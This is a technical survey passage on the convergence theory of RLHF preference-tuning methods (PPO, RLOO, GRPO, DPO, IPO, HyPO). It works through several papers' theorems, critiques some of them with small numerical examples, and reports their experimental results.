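*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared PPO with TRPO in reinforcement learning more generally. It found that most of PPO's gain in reward over TRPO came from "code-level optimizations", changes that appear only in implementations or as minor details in papers. These changes also fundamentally altered how the methods worked. A convergence theorem for the clipped objective alone leaves them out, so it cannot explain most of PPO's gain.

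Choices outside the objective can also have large effects in language models. In the NarrativeQA tests by Razin and colleagues, multiplying PPO's learning rate by ten reduced the training reward from 0.10 to 0.01. This result comes from one setting on one small model, and the tests did not isolate the effects of the code-level changes that Engstrom and colleagues studied.

The critic is a larger component, and developers have learned to train models without it. Razin and colleagues chose a method without a critic for their 2025 experiments because it uses far fewer resources than PPO and had performed competitively in earlier work.

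### RLOO and GRPO

That method was REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). It samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the average of the others:

$$\hat g = \frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(r_i-\bar r_{-i}\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i).$$

The average $\bar r_{-i}$ leaves out $r_i$ and is therefore independent of $y_i$, so subtracting it reduces noise without biasing the gradient. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, subtracts the average of the whole group instead. This change only multiplies the estimate by $(G-1)/G$. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and it keeps PPO's clipped ratios and a KL penalty. Neither method requires assumptions about how a critic learns.

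Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, rewrite the leave-one-out estimate as an average over all pairs of responses in the group, where each pair contributes

$$\tfrac12\,(r_i-r_j)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_i)-\nabla\log\pi(y_j)\big).$$

Each pair raises the log-probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, in proportion to the reward gap. If all rewards in the group are equal, the estimate is zero. With pass-or-fail rewards and a success rate of 1%, this happens in 92% of groups of 8 and 53% of groups of 64.

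The pairwise form also lets Zhou and colleagues calculate the estimate's error. For a fixed prompt, the mean squared error equals that of an ideal method that knows the true expected reward, plus a term of order $1/G^2$. In tests on 500 arithmetic problems with models of 0.5 billion parameters, the two errors were close at $G=8$. For a fixed sampling budget, a larger group means fewer prompts, so there is a best group size. On the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, the best size was 32 at most checkpoints, but most of the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

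Zhou and colleagues then prove convergence to the best policy. Let $\Delta_n$ be the expected gap to the highest reward after $n$ steps with a constant learning rate $\eta$ below $1/(2L)$, where $L$ is the smoothness constant. If $M$ is the largest mean squared error of the gradient estimate, then

$$\Delta_n \le \big(1-2\mu\eta+L\mu\eta^2\big)^n\,\Delta_0 + \frac{L\eta M}{4\mu-2L\mu\eta}.$$

The first term shrinks by a constant factor per step, and the second is a floor due to noise. If the learning rate falls as $1/n$, the gap shrinks as $1/n$.

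The theorem depends on $\mu$, the constant in the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which is a version of gradient domination. The condition requires the squared gradient to be at least $2\mu$ times the gap for every setting of the parameters, which rules out the flat regions described above. In the two-response problem with rewards of 1 and 0, let $p$ be the probability of the better response, and let the only parameter be the log-odds of $p$. The gradient is $p(1-p)$ and the gap is $1-p$, so $\mu$ can be at most $p^2(1-p)/2$. No positive $\mu$ works for every $p$. If training may reach $p=0.001$, then $\mu$ is at most about $5\times10^{-7}$, and the noise floor is at least about $500{,}000\,L\eta M$.

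This convergence rate does not cover GRPO's normalisation, reuse of samples or KL penalty. A supplement extends the error analysis to all three and shows that the parameters still converge, but gives no rate. Zhou and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Pang and Jin that bounds the expected squared gradient of GRPO's KL-regularised objective, which is a guarantee about stationary points.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. For pass-or-fail rewards with success probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so with a large group the average gradient becomes

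$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big).$$

Davis and Recht proved in 2025 that GRPO maximises this kind of arcsine transformation instead of the expected reward. Both objectives are highest at $p=1$ on a single prompt, but they weight prompts differently. Increasing $p$ from 1% to 2% raises the arcsine objective about four times as much as increasing it from 50% to 51%. At $p=0.001$, normalisation makes the gradient about 32 times larger, which partly offsets the vanishing gradient, but normalisation doesn't help when every response in the group fails.

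*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets the division as an adjustment to the local curvature of the objective and proves that it speeds up convergence under conditions on how the reward variance differs between prompts. In its experiments, normalisation helped only when these variances differed. The theorems cover log-linear policies trained on fresh samples with verifiable rewards, such as automatic checks of a mathematical answer.

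*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes GRPO with a KL penalty as a recursion in which each iteration's success probability depends on the previous one. If the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is large enough, the sequence converges from nearby starting points to a fixed value above the reference model's success rate. The result applies to this recursion, so it does not establish that gradient steps on a neural network would follow the same path.

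## Does DPO training converge, and to what?

Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, so it minimises an ordinary function of the weights, and textbook optimisation theory applies. In PPO, the training data changes during the run because each new policy generates new responses. For log-linear policies, the theory gives DPO a kind of global guarantee that policy gradient methods lack, but for neural networks it guarantees only convergence to stationary points. Neither result implies that the policy converges, because the loss can approach its lowest value while the policy keeps changing.

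### The log-linear case

In symbols, a log-linear policy with features $\phi(x,y)$ is

$$\pi_\theta(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)}}{Z_\theta(x)}.$$

Its implicit reward is $\beta\,\theta^\top\phi(x,y) - \beta\log Z_\theta(x)$. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so the normalising constant $Z_\theta(x)$ cancels from the difference. For $n$ pairs, let $\Delta_i$ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The DPO loss is then

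$$\mathcal L(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\big(1+e^{-\beta\,\theta^\top\Delta_i}\big),$$

which is logistic regression on the inputs $\beta\Delta_i$. With $m_i = \beta\,\theta^\top\Delta_i$, its matrix of second derivatives is

$$\frac{\beta^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma(m_i)\,\sigma(-m_i)\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top.$$

No direction has negative curvature, so the loss is convex and every stationary point is a global minimum. The product $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$ never exceeds 1/4. If $D$ is the length of the longest $\Delta_i$, the gradient therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\beta^2D^2/4$. Gradient descent with step size $4/(\beta^2D^2)$ satisfies the standard bound

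$$\mathcal L(\theta_T)-\mathcal L(\theta^*) \le \frac{\beta^2D^2\,\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|^2}{8T},$$

provided that a finite minimiser $\theta^*$ exists.

A tabular softmax policy is the special case with one feature per response, so the guarantee covers the setting in which softmax policy gradient can take exponential time. In the earlier two-response example, with rewards of 1 and 0, $\beta=0.5$ and a uniform reference, consider a policy that starts with a probability of 0.001 for A. The gradient in the log-odds is 0.35 for DPO, with labels that follow Bradley–Terry, and 0.004 for $J$. With steps of size 1, DPO brings A to 50% in 28 steps, while gradient ascent on $J$ takes more than 250. Step sizes for two different functions are not strictly comparable, but policy gradient is slower here because it weights A by how often the policy writes it, while DPO's data already contains the comparison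 between the two responses.

However, the minimum of the DPO loss need not be the best available policy. In the earlier example, the three responses have features −1, 0 and 1 and rewards 0.8, 0 and 1. Suppose the reference is uniform, $\beta=0.1$, and labellers compare all three pairs equally often, without limit. DPO then converges to $\theta=0.94$ from any starting point, where $J$ is 0.70. Gradient ascent on $J$ from $\theta=-1$ approaches about −8, where $J$ is 0.69. The best value of $J$, 0.89, lies near $\theta=10$. The DPO loss and $J$ have different optima here because no $\theta$ represents $\pi^*$.

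### Stationary points for neural networks

The log-probabilities of a neural network are not linear in its weights, so the loss is no longer convex. Smoothness alone still gives a bound on the gradient. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, prove one for stochastic gradient descent with a softmax policy:

$$\min_{t\le T}\|\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_t)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\mathcal L(\theta_1)-\mathcal L^*}{\sum_t\alpha_t} + \frac{2\beta^2G^2\sum_t\alpha_t^2}{\sum_t\alpha_t}.$$

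Here $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, $G$ is an upper limit on the norm of a sampled gradient, and $\mathcal L^*$ is the lowest loss. The bound goes to zero if the learning rates have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, but under those conditions it cannot shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$. The paper quotes a convergence rate of $1/T$, which standard theory gives for exact gradients and a fixed learning rate.

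Formally, this is the kind of result that Döring and colleagues proved for PPO, without the error terms from clipping, reused samples and the critic. But it concerns a different function. The two gradients make the difference exact. Fix a prompt, and for two responses $y$ and $y'$ let $\Delta r$ be the reward gap, $\Delta\hat r$ the gap in implicit reward, and $g$ the difference $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y')$. The gradient of the KL-regularised objective is

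$$\nabla J = \tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(\Delta r-\Delta\hat r)\,g\big],$$

and the DPO descent direction, with Bradley–Terry labels, is

$$-\nabla\mathcal L = \beta\,\mathbb E_{(y,y')\sim\mathcal D}\big[\big(\sigma(\Delta r)-\sigma(\Delta\hat r)\big)\,g\big].$$

The first expression averages over pairs sampled from the current policy and measures the error in units of reward. The second averages over pairs in the dataset $\mathcal D$ and measures the error in preference probability. Both are zero at $\pi^*$, where the two gaps agree for every pair. Elsewhere, a stationary point of one objective may not be a stationary point of the other. In the three-response example, the DPO gradient is zero at $\theta=0.94$, but $J$ still has a slope of 0.13 there.

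*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* also concludes that a smaller $\beta$ speeds up convergence, because it shrinks the second term of the bound. That inference is unreliable because $\beta$ multiplies the gradient, so a small $\beta$ makes the gradient small however far the policy is from its target. With two responses and learning rate $\eta$, one step changes $\Delta\hat r$ by $\eta\beta^2\big(\sigma(\Delta r)-\sigma(\Delta\hat r)\big)$. At a fixed learning rate, halving $\beta$ therefore makes progress four times slower. But a smaller $\beta$ also makes the loss smoother, which permits a learning rate proportional to $1/\beta^2$, and that cancels the slowdown.

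### The minimiser with unlimited labels

With a tabular policy, the target of DPO is easy to establish. Suppose that every pair of responses to a prompt appears in the data with positive probability, that labels follow Bradley–Terry, and that the reference gives every response a positive probability. For one pair, let $p=\sigma(\Delta r)$ be the true chance that the first response wins and $q=\sigma(\Delta\hat r)$ the chance that the policy implies. The expected loss on this pair is

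$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q) = H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the label, which the policy cannot change. The second term is zero only if $q=p$. Since $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, that means $\Delta\hat r=\Delta r$.

The implicit reward of $\pi^*$ equals the true reward minus a constant, so $\pi^*$ matches the reward gap for every pair and therefore minimises the loss. Any minimiser must match every gap, so its implicit reward is $r(y)+c$ for some constant $c$. Its probabilities are then $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(r(y)+c)/\beta}$, and because they must sum to one, the policy is $\pi^*$.

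The proof does not depend on how often each pair appears, which affects the speed of training but not the minimiser. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* argues instead that DPO's target deviates from $\pi^*$ because the data come from a fixed distribution rather than the current policy. Its theorem shows that the offline loss and an online version differ by terms that depend on the policy, but the two losses still have the same minimiser. The sampling distribution does matter when some responses never appear or when the policy cannot represent $\pi^*$. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, state that $\pi^*$ minimises the loss whatever the sampling distribution, but is not the only minimiser when the data omit some responses.

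### One label per pair

Real datasets usually contain each pair once, with one label. The loss on such a pair is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m=\Delta\hat r$ is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. The loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, so it has no finite minimiser, as with the ten unanimous labels earlier.

The speed of this drift has a closed form. Let the policy's only parameter be the log-odds of the preferred response, and let training start at the reference and take infinitely small steps. Then

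$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\frac{\beta^2}{1+e^m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e^m+m = 1+\beta^2t.$$

The margin grows roughly as $\log(\beta^2t)$ and the loss shrinks roughly as $1/(\beta^2t)$. The loss converges, but the policy does not.

$\beta$ does not provide a stopping point either. It sets how far the policy moves for a given margin $m$, shifting the log-odds by $m/\beta$. At $\beta=0.5$, the margin reaches 5 at about $t=610$, when the log-odds have moved by 10. At $\beta=0.1$, it reaches 5 at about $t=15{,}200$, when the log-odds have moved by 50. If the true reward gap were 1, the optimal policy's log-odds would have moved by only 2 at $\beta=0.5$ and 10 at $\beta=0.1$.

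The same thing happens in a log-linear model whenever some $\theta$ ranks every training pair correctly, because scaling up that $\theta$ keeps lowering the loss. Such a $\theta$ always exists if the vectors $\Delta_i$ are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as pairs. Language models have far more weights than preference datasets have pairs, so they can normally fit every label.

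Azar and colleagues identified unanimous labels as a problem for DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023). True unanimity is rare, but small samples often look unanimous. For example, a response that wins 80% of comparisons has a 64% chance of winning its first two.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss by a squared one:

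$$\mathcal L_{\text{IPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb E\bigg[\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\frac1{2\beta}\Big)^2\bigg].$$

A pair with one label now has a finite target, since the loss is zero when the log-odds have shifted by $1/(2\beta)$ and rises if they shift further. If the first response wins a fraction $\hat p$ of several comparisons, the shift that minimizes the loss is $(2\hat p-1)/(2\beta)$. The table shows both losses applied to the two-response example with $\beta=0.5$ and a uniform reference.

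| Labels in favour of A | Probability of A under DPO | Probability of A under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.845 | 0.599 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.941 | 0.646 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 73.1% of unlimited labels | 0.881 | 0.614 |

A lucky run of labels affects IPO much less, but IPO also has a different target. It maximises the chance of winning a comparison instead of the Bradley–Terry reward, with a KL penalty in both cases. Even with unlimited labels, it therefore ends at 0.614, while the optimum of $J$ is 0.881. A smaller $\beta$ would move IPO's result closer to that optimum, but no single value makes the two targets agree for all reward gaps.

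### Does an explicit reward model have the same defect?

On a pair with one label, the score gap of an unconstrained reward model also grows without limit. If both methods stop at a margin of $m$ and the RLHF pipeline then finds the exact optimum of $J$, both shift the pair's log-odds by $m/\beta$, so on this pair alone the explicit reward model does not make the shift any smaller.

Azar and colleagues argued that, in practice, reward models tend to underfit, so the gaps between their scores stay finite and the KL penalty can hold the policy near the reference. DPO skips the reward model and loses this regularisation. With a separate reward model, a developer can stop its training early, penalise large scores or check its accuracy on held-out pairs. Once the reward model is frozen, PPO has a finite target however long it runs. In DPO the policy itself defines the margin, so every further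 epoch moves the policy.

DPO can also have a finite target. If the loss includes a 10% probability that each label is wrong, the margin that minimizes it is $\log 9\approx2.2$. Without such an allowance for label error, the drift can be severe. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* cites a 2024 finding by Fisch and colleagues that implicit rewards tend towards infinite magnitude, often leaving even preferred responses with almost no probability.

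### How the choice of pairs affects the rate

The drift disappears if the preference probabilities are known. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) analyse this idealised case in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, with a tabular policy, exact gradients and rewards between 0 and 1. They study how fast the error $\Delta r-\Delta\hat r$ falls when training starts at the reference policy and uses a learning rate of $1/(\beta^2|\mathcal Y|)$, where $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of responses.

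If both responses in a pair come from a uniform distribution, DPO converges linearly, with an error of at most $0.588^T$ after $T$ steps. Two other samplers give quadratic convergence, with bounds of $0.5^{2^T-1}$ and $0.611^{2^T-1}$. These bounds guarantee an error below one in a million after 27 steps with uniform sampling and after five with either of the other samplers.

The improvement comes from correcting for the slope of the sigmoid. DPO's gradient contains the error in preference probability, which is approximately $\sigma'(\Delta r)$ times the error in reward. This slope is 0.25 for a gap of 0 and 0.197 for a gap of 1. With uniform sampling, pairs with different gaps therefore improve at different speeds, and no single learning rate suits them all. Sampling each pair in proportion to $1/\sigma'(\Delta r)$ evens out the speeds. The right learning rate then cancels the whole linear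 part of the error, leaving only terms of second order, much as in Newton's method. The identity

$$\frac1{\sigma'(z)} = 2+e^z+e^{-z}$$

shows how to build such a sampler. The constant comes from uniform pairs. The exponentials come from pairs in which one response has a probability proportional to $e^{r}$ and the other a probability proportional to $e^{-r}$.

This sampler requires the true reward, which nobody has. The second one uses the implicit reward of the current policy instead, and it still converges quadratically. In the two-response example, the errors are as follows:

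| Step | Uniform sampler | True-reward sampler | Implicit-reward sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.076 | 0.175 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.0072 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.0032 | 0.000012 | 0.0000004 |
| 4 | 0.00068 | below $10^{-10}$ | below $10^{-13}$ |

Shi and colleagues also prove that uniform sampling converges at best linearly in a problem with three responses whose rewards are 0, 1/3 and 1, for any learning rate up to twice the one above. They show that the gap in $J$ is at most the average error over pairs with one response from $\pi^*$ and one from the current policy. Their rates therefore establish global convergence for the KL-regularised objective itself, which smoothness alone could not.

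The advantage shrinks when gradients are noisy. If the noise has scale $s<1/576$, the root-mean-square error of both designed samplers falls to at most $14s$ after about $\log(1/s)$ steps. The implicit-reward version must reject some pairs with large margins to achieve this. The proof does not extend to uniform sampling, and Shi and colleagues leave a lower bound for that case as an open problem.

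None of these samplers works directly on text. Almost all possible responses are gibberish, so uniform pairs would be useless, and a fixed dataset allows no new sampling. The practical version is a form of online DPO that draws some pairs from the current policy and others from two mixtures of the current and reference policies, made by combining their token logits. A reward model labels the pairs. Shi and colleagues trained models for three rounds on two datasets and measured how often they beat the reference model on test prompts.

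| Method | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DPO | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| On-policy DPO | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| Hybrid sampling, one response from each policy | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Designed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Drawing the pairs from the current policy produces most of the gain over vanilla DPO. The designed sampler adds 2.4 points over on-policy DPO on the first dataset and 0.9 on the second, where its standard deviation across three seeds was 1.7. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the results, and Shi and colleagues did not test on public benchmarks. The experiments support on-policy sampling more clearly than the theory of quadratic convergence.

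Kim and colleagues study sampling in a model where responses are numbers. The policy draws $y$ from a normal distribution with mean $w^\top x$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the reward is minus the squared distance from a correct answer $w^{*\top}x$. After each round of DPO the new policy becomes the reference. If every round finds its exact minimiser and the data cover all responses, then after $t$ rounds

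$$w_t-w^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta+2t\sigma_0^2}\,(w_0-w^*), \qquad \sigma_t^2=\frac{\beta\,\sigma_0^2}{\beta+2t\sigma_0^2}.$$

With $\beta=\sigma_0=1$, a third of the initial error remains after one round and about 5% after ten. The variance shrinks by the same factor, so the policy approaches a single best answer rather than the optimum for a fixed $\beta$. This matches the moving-reference version of PPO, where $t$ rounds have the same effect as a penalty of $\beta/t$. The theorem does not cover how many gradient steps each round needs.

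Within a round, Kim and colleagues compare ordinary pairs with pairs in which one response is the best of $K$ samples. The selected response increases the curvature of the loss far from the correct answer, which should help optimisation, but close to the correct answer their formula gives less curvature than ordinary sampling. They make a similar claim about the size of the gradient, but derive only an upper limit, and a higher limit does not prove a larger gradient. In their test, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for one round with better preferred responses won 52.7% of comparisons against DPO on the original data, and after a second round it won 58.6%.

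*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* recommends choosing pairs for which the reward and the current policy both show a large gap in the same direction. Its theorem, as printed, does not support this. The weight $\mu$ on such pairs lies between 0 and 1, where 1 corresponds to uniform sampling. The theorem's distribution therefore samples them less often than uniform sampling and yields a larger bound. The recommendation is also doubtful because a pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin has a small gradient, so adding such pairs can make training look converged without improving the policy.

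### Is the equivalence with RLHF conditional?

The main theorem of *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* contradicts the tabular proof above. It states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if $\pi^*$ favours the preferred response in every training pair. This condition fails in the earlier example where the reference policy gave the better response a probability of 0.05.

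A single pair is enough to test the claim. Let the reference odds of the preferred response against the rejected one be 1:100, the reward gap 1 and $\beta=0.5$. RLHF multiplies the odds by $e^{1/0.5}=e^2$, which gives 0.074. DPO with unlimited Bradley–Terry labels chooses the odds that satisfy

$$\sigma\Big(0.5\,\log\frac{\text{odds}}{0.01}\Big)=\sigma(1),$$

so $\log(\text{odds}/0.01)=2$ and the answer is again 0.074. Both optimal policies write the rejected response about 13.5 times as often as the preferred one. The condition fails, and the two methods still agree.

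The paper acknowledges in an appendix that the algebra holds whichever response $\pi^*$ favours. It attributes the disagreement to the loss, which always falls as the margin grows, so that DPO's optimum is infinite while RLHF's is finite. This is true when all labels for a pair prefer the same response. But in that case DPO's optimum is infinite whether or not $\pi^*$ favours the preferred response, so the condition on $\pi^*$ makes no difference.

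The proof switches between these two kinds of data. To show that the condition is necessary, it moves the policy from $\pi^*$ towards the winner and counts only labels that favour the winner. In the example, raising the margin from 1 to 2 lowers that part of the loss from 0.313 to 0.127. But under Bradley–Terry, 27% of labels favour the loser, and when these are included, the same change raises the average loss from 0.582 to 0.665. The other half of the proof, which shows that $\pi^*$ is optimal when the condition holds, relies on these reversed labels. Once they are included, the argument doesn't require the condition.

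The paper's account of what DPO rewards is better supported. The loss measures *relative* preference, meaning how far the policy has moved towards the chosen response compared with the reference. Users care more about *absolute* preference, meaning which response the model is more likely to write. In the example, the loss falls from 0.693 at the reference to its minimum of 0.582, but the model favours the rejected response throughout. A falling loss is therefore not evidence that the policy has come to favour the chosen response. RLHF with the same reference reaches the same policy, which the paper describes as the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty.

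Its case for intervening is practical. Developers use preference tuning because the reference is imperfect, so a method that keeps the reference's mistakes may not meet their needs. The weight on a pair also shrinks as the policy improves, which slows training before the policy gives both responses equal probability. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight falls from 0.5 to only 0.39 by that point if the reference odds are 1:100, but to 0.009 if the reference log-odds are −47.

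Log-odds that extreme are common for whole responses. On a preference dataset for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the reference log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.7, and 45.5% of pairs violated the condition at $\beta=0.1$. A response's probability is a product over its tokens, so longer responses tend to have lower probabilities whatever their quality, and the 45.5% is therefore not the rate at which the model answers badly. The reward scale is also doubtful, because the average reward gap of 0.02 would make Bradley–Terry labels almost random. A larger gap would change the number of violations only moderately, given how widely the log-odds vary.

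The proposed remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), subtracts a margin from the DPO logit so that the policy must move further towards the winner. The margin is

$$\gamma\Big(\frac1{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}+\frac1{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ sets its strength. For whole responses this formula cannot be taken literally. At $\gamma=0.25$, a response with a probability of $10^{-50}$ would demand a margin above $10^{49}$.

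In the reported experiments, CPO scored 32.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 28.9% for DPO. The gap was much wider after the researchers damaged the reference by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. When they used 20% of the data for this fine-tuning, the length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark was 27.6% for CPO and 17.2% for DPO. At 40%, it was 24.3% for CPO and 16.0% for DPO. CPO also got worse, since it had scored 34.0% with the undamaged reference and the same judge. These results show that DPO depends heavily on its reference, as the formula for $\pi^*$ predicts. The comparison did not include PPO, so it does not show whether RLHF would have avoided the problem.

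## What does a fixed preference dataset cost DPO?

The proof that $\pi^*$ is the only minimiser of the DPO loss requires every pair of responses to a prompt to appear in the data. Real datasets contain a handful of responses per prompt, often just two. The DPO loss does not directly constrain the missing responses, but the policy still has to give them some probability.

### Three kinds of coverage

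Let $\mu(y|x)$ be the probability that data collection produces the response $y$ to prompt $x$. Theorists measure how well the data cover a policy $\pi$ with the density ratio $\pi(y|x)/\mu(y|x)$. If this ratio never exceeds $C$, the average error on responses sampled from $\pi$ is at most $C$ times the average error on the data.

Global coverage bounds the ratio for every possible policy, including one that always gives the same answer, so every response must have probability at least $1/C$ in the data. Local coverage bounds it only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. Single-policy coverage bounds it for one good policy, usually $\pi^*$.

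In the earlier example, the reference gives A a probability of 0.05 and B 0.95, the reward gap is 1, and $\beta = 0.5$. We now assume that the data come from the reference.

| Coverage | Policies it must hold for | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Global | All, including "always A" | 20 |
| Local | KL of at most 1 from the reference | 11.1 |
| Single-policy | $\pi^*$, which gives A 0.28 | 5.6 |

These numbers are close when there are two possible responses. With $10^{470}$ possible responses, the global ratio is at least $10^{470}$. When rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the ratio for $\pi^*$ is at most $e^{R/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 for $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$.

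### A response that nobody compared

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of what can go wrong. One prompt has three responses, and the dataset contains a single comparison, in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$.

| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One minimiser of the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

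If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log\big(1+(b/a)^\beta\big)$. It reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b=0$ and $a$ is positive, so the remaining probability can go to $y_3$, even though the data contain no information about it. PPO's objective rules this out because the KL divergence is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that every policy PPO can reach through a reward model fitted to the data also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss can't be reached by PPO in this way.

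The example depends on the reference giving $y_3$ a probability of exactly zero. This doesn't happen in practice, because a language model with a softmax output gives every token some probability. The example also depends on how the DPO loss treats responses that the reference never generates. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define DPO so that any policy that generates such responses has an infinitely bad objective, and under that definition the 0.9 policy is not a solution.

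Now let the reference give $y_3$ a probability of 0.001 and split the rest equally. The policy in the table still minimises the DPO loss, but PPO can now favour $y_3$ too if the reward model overrates it. At $\beta=0.1$, a score 0.84 above that of $y_1$ is enough to make the optimal policy generate $y_3$ nine times as often as $y_1$. No comparison involves $y_3$, so the reward model's loss does not prevent such a score. Once the reference gives every response some probability, any policy that does the same is optimal for its own implicit reward, so the strict difference between the two sets of solutions depends on the reference giving $y_3$ zero probability.

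The table also doesn't show whether training would find the bad policy. With a separate logit for each response, gradient descent from the reference raises the logit of $y_1$ and lowers that of $y_2$ by the same amount, which makes $y_3$ less likely. The outcome can differ in networks with shared weights. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight responses, with comparisons for only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave high scores to uncovered responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

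### Why RLHF can need less coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) object in *The Importance of Online Data* that this counterexample allows DPO's implicit reward to be arbitrarily wrong, and that a preference that holds with certainty requires an infinite reward gap. They prove a separation even when the true reward is bounded and the implicit reward, including its normalising constant, matches it with an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on responses drawn from the reference policy.

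Even so, DPO can fail when the reference omits a response. Suppose it covers $y_1$ and $y_2$ but not $y_3$, and the implicit reward is too low by $\sqrt\varepsilon$ on both covered responses. Then

$$\pi(y_i) = \pi^*(y_i)\,e^{-\sqrt\varepsilon/\beta}, \qquad i=1,2.$$

The optimal probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$ add up to one, so these add up to less than one, and the remainder goes to $y_3$. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\beta=0.1$, the reward error is only 0.01, but $y_3$ gets a probability of 9.5%. The KL divergence is then infinite and $J=-\infty$. The error doesn't change the loss, because it is the same for both covered responses and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

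This proof also uses an exact zero, but the loss can still be large without one. If the reference gives $y_3$ a probability of $10^{-50}$ and $y_3$'s reward is similar to the others, the same policy loses about 1.1 in $J$, which is a lot when rewards differ by about 1.

When global coverage does hold, with constant $C_{\text{glo}}$, DPO has a guarantee. The gap in $J$ is at most the expected difference between two reward errors, one on a response from $\pi^*$ and one on a response from the DPO policy. Moving from these policies to the reference, where the error is known to be small, costs a factor of $C_{\text{glo}}$:

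$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

For RLHF, Song and colleagues assume that the learned reward never exceeds $R'$ in absolute value and that the policy step finds the exact optimum. The optimal policy must score at least as well on the learned objective as the reference, which pays no KL penalty. The penalty it pays therefore can't exceed the reward it gains, which is at most $2R'$, so

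$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

This keeps the policy in a known neighbourhood of the reference, and the same argument gives a gap of $O(C_{\text{KL}}\sqrt\varepsilon)$. Here $C_{\text{KL}}$ is the local coverage constant for that neighbourhood, which is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$.

The neighbourhood can still be very large. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the KL limit is 20, and Song and colleagues note that a limit of $k$ allows density ratios of around $e^{k/\pi(y)}$. For a response that has probability 1/2 under the policy, this is $e^{40}$, or about $2\times10^{17}$. Song and colleagues also conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for RLHF with a KL penalty. The survey by Raheja and Pochhi restates the theorem as if single-policy coverage were sufficient, and attributes the advantage of online methods to their ability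 to explore. The proof relies on the bounded reward and the KL penalty, not on exploration.

### Adding the missing KL penalty

The proof suggests a fix that needs no reward model. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) trains on the fixed pairs with the DPO loss and adds a penalty of $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Estimating this penalty requires sampling responses from the model during training and comparing their probabilities under the model and the reference, but the responses don't need labels.

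They tested HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, using two sizes of the Pythia model and GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

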